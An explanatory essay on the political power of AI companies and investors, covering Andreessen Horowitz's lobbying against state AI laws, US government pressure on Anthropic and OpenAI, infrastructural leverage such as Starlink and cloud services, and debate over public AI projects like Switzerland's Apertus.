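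Andreessen Horowitz manages $90bn and has invested in more than 142 AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI, and Andreessen sits on Meta's board, according to *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026). This profile was published by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that is very critical of him. It also records $6.24m in federal lobbying between 2023 and 2025, and $75m from Andreessen and his firm for Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates friendly to AI.

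Andreessen's firm reportedly helped shape Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. His best argument against those laws is the cost of complying with them. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," he wrote a month before the order. A company with ten employees can't track fifty sets of rules, while Google can hire a law firm in every state. A single national standard would therefore help small companies more than large ones, at least if it replaced the state laws rather than merely abolishing them.

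The argument is much weaker for some of the laws the firm has fought. The firm lobbied against California's SB 53, which concerns large AI developers, and against an earlier California bill on frontier models, which the governor vetoed. In New York, lobbying by the firm, OpenAI and others helped to narrow an AI safety law considerably. Few start-ups train frontier models, so blocking or weakening such laws mostly benefits the companies that do. Andreessen could reply that start-ups build on those models and suffer if regulation makes the models slower or more expensive, but then Little Tech's interests would depend on Big Tech's prosperity.

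None of the campaigns in the Revolving Door Project's profile targets the market power of the five giants. The Project had no reason to look for one, so the omission proves little. Still, a venture capital firm profits when a start-up grows into a giant or sells itself to one, and strict merger control would make such sales harder. So Andreessen Horowitz could want OpenAI to beat Google without wanting power in the industry to be more widely spread.

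The fate of the May order is further evidence of this. According to Semafor, Musk and his allies succeeded by appealing to people in the administration who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, including staff in the vice-president's office. Thornhill had counted JD Vance among Little Tech's possible allies, but this time some of Vance's staff took the same side as the head of Meta. Lobbying in the name of Little Tech has probably helped some start-ups, but so far it has done more to free the largest AI developers from regulation than to limit their power.

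Voters have been harder to win over. AI billionaires spent more than $29m on a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, Mukunda writes, with different companies and their executives backing different candidates. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. The Argument, an online magazine, says Leading the Future's strategy has already failed because Americans are beginning to care about AI, whereas few ever paid attention to cryptocurrency. But Mukunda argues that, after this race, every politician knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes, and that some will be careful even if such spending usually fails.

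### Government power over AI companies

Thornhill thought the president had more power than the tech leaders, and the treatment of Anthropic is the best evidence that he was right. The company refused to let the Defense Department use its models to power fully autonomous weapons. Officials then began phasing the models out over six months, while other officials, as Platformer noted, were trying to expand agencies' access to them. In *Trump’s Two-Faced AI Policy*, Jung accuses the administration of using government purchasing to punish the company for refusing to comply, and reports that a judge called the administration's actions "Orwellian". Separately, Washington placed export controls on Anthropic that briefly cut off users worldwide from its most capable models, according to the New Statesman.

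Regulators have also acted. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena doesn't establish that a company did anything wrong, but it forces the company to hand over evidence, whereas the June order and the September accord are not compulsory. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI despite Altman's access to the president.

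Both companies are outside the five giants, and the consumer protection inquiry is not about market power. These cases show that the American state can badly hurt an AI company, but they are weaker evidence that it can restrain Alphabet or Amazon, which have far more customers and revenue. The courts in Anthropic's case also show that a president's power over a company has limits, which the image of a king and his courtiers leaves out.

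### How infrastructure becomes leverage

*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short academic essays, describes a kind of power that, unlike lobbying, does not depend on persuasion. Alina Utrata, one of the contributors, calls it infrastructural power, the ability to control or turn off a computer system on which a state or its citizens depend.

The dependence builds gradually. A government moves a service onto a company's system because it is cheaper or better than anything the government could build. Staff and records follow, and after some years moving them elsewhere would be slow and risky. The company can then do serious damage by withdrawing the system. Officials considering fining or suing the company have to take that into account, even if nobody has made a threat.

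Utrata's main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. In her account, Musk disabled it in 2022 to thwart a planned Ukrainian counteroffensive. A senior Pentagon official, recalling meetings about what to do, later said, "It wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract." Ukraine's army relied on the service, and the American government had no obvious legal way to make Musk provide it.

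She also describes how Musk's team at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in Trump's second administration, took over computer systems at federal agencies. Court documents showed that people affiliated with the department could read and alter Treasury code that controls payments. This is a weaker example of corporate power, because Trump appointed Musk, who without the president's backing would have had no more access to the Treasury's computers than any other contractor.

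Cloud computing is an example closer to Big Tech. Amazon's cloud business claimed in 2020 to serve more than 6,000 government agencies, and its American customers included the CIA and the National Security Agency. Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud. Utrata suggests that a cloud company might one day threaten to cut off a government, but gives no case of one doing so. The company would have a lot to lose, because other governments would start looking for new suppliers.

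Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue in the same collection that governments are also directing technology companies. Apple tried to stay neutral between the United States and China by moving some production to India and Vietnam, and the Trump administration rebuked it for not moving the work to America. Together, these two arguments give other countries reason to worry, because a British or Japanese ministry that runs on an American cloud has to trust both the company that owns it and the government that can give that company orders. The controls on Anthropic showed how quickly an order from Washington could affect foreign users.

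### The case for public AI

One response is for governments to build some AI themselves. Thornhill came closest to recommending this in 2023, when he supported an international laboratory modelled on Cern. He does not appear to have commented publicly on Apertus, the Swiss public model.

In September 2024, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American research group, argued in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that the government should own and run some layers of AI, such as cloud infrastructure, data and models, and regulate private companies rather like public utilities. A contractor with different politics could not cut off a government that had its own systems. The government's staff would know enough to judge what companies were trying to sell it, and companies would have to offer it better terms because it could do without them.

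Apertus is a public AI model that two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8bn and 70bn parameters. According to their technical report, they trained it on 15tn tokens (words or pieces of words) from over 1,800 languages, and about 40% of the material was not in English. They used only openly available data and left out pages from websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even pages collected before the request. They published the training code and data preparation scripts along with the parameters, so outsiders can check how they made the model, which isn't possible with most open-weight releases.

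The Apertus team used up to 4,096 Nvidia processors in Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer. Each is roughly equivalent to an H100, the chip Epoch AI uses as its unit of computing power, and by that measure Abilene alone has about 250 times as much. Anyone can download Apertus, and Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offered it to business customers, but this is not evidence that many people have chosen it over ChatGPT.

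In *A critique of the call for public AI*, a reply to the Vanderbilt paper, Glenn Lockwood argues that the public sector cannot "create its own shadow version of what the AI industry has collectively done". Lockwood works in the AI infrastructure business and used to work on government supercomputing. His main objection is that the government would have to pay leading AI specialists more than the president earns, and he thinks many would still leave because consensus and bureaucracy slow the work. He adds that training frontier models in parallel with industry would be extremely expensive "even by government standards", and that when Congress fails to pass a budget, a public data centre full of expensive chips might sit unused.

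He prefers partnership. American science agencies already get supercomputers by working with contractors, without owning a chipmaker or designing every part themselves. Much of the software behind AI is also open to anyone. Brookings (2026) similarly finds that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications, and recommends alliances that reduce the risks of dependence.

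Apertus supports Lockwood's point about scale, and its reliance on Nvidia's chips supports Brookings's argument. But Apertus shows that a public team can recruit enough skilled people to train a large model when it isn't trying to win the AI race. Advocates of public AI can therefore accept most of Lockwood's objection and aim lower. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* defines sovereignty as the ability to keep critical capabilities going under stress, and explicitly rejects building everything at home. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes a national open-source laboratory for Britain that would draw on software others have already written.

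Lockwood is less convincing on whether governments need a fallback. The Vanderbilt paper warned that a contractor might withhold a critical product over a political disagreement, and Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever done so. Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons is now a partial answer. Many people will think the company was right, but the government still found that a supplier's principles could limit its use of a product. A ministry with its own copy of an open model would not face that problem, and an export control could not cut off its access. The model would be much weaker than the best commercial ones, which matters little for sorting letters or translating forms but a great deal for finding flaws in software.

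A fallback also needs users to keep working. Sarah Logan, another contributor to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, writes that European attempts to build a sovereign cloud have so far failed, partly because European companies prefer the American services. Some governments have used the projects mainly to bargain for better deals with the American companies. Those deals may be worth having, but a country that always settles for one will still have no alternative if the service stops.
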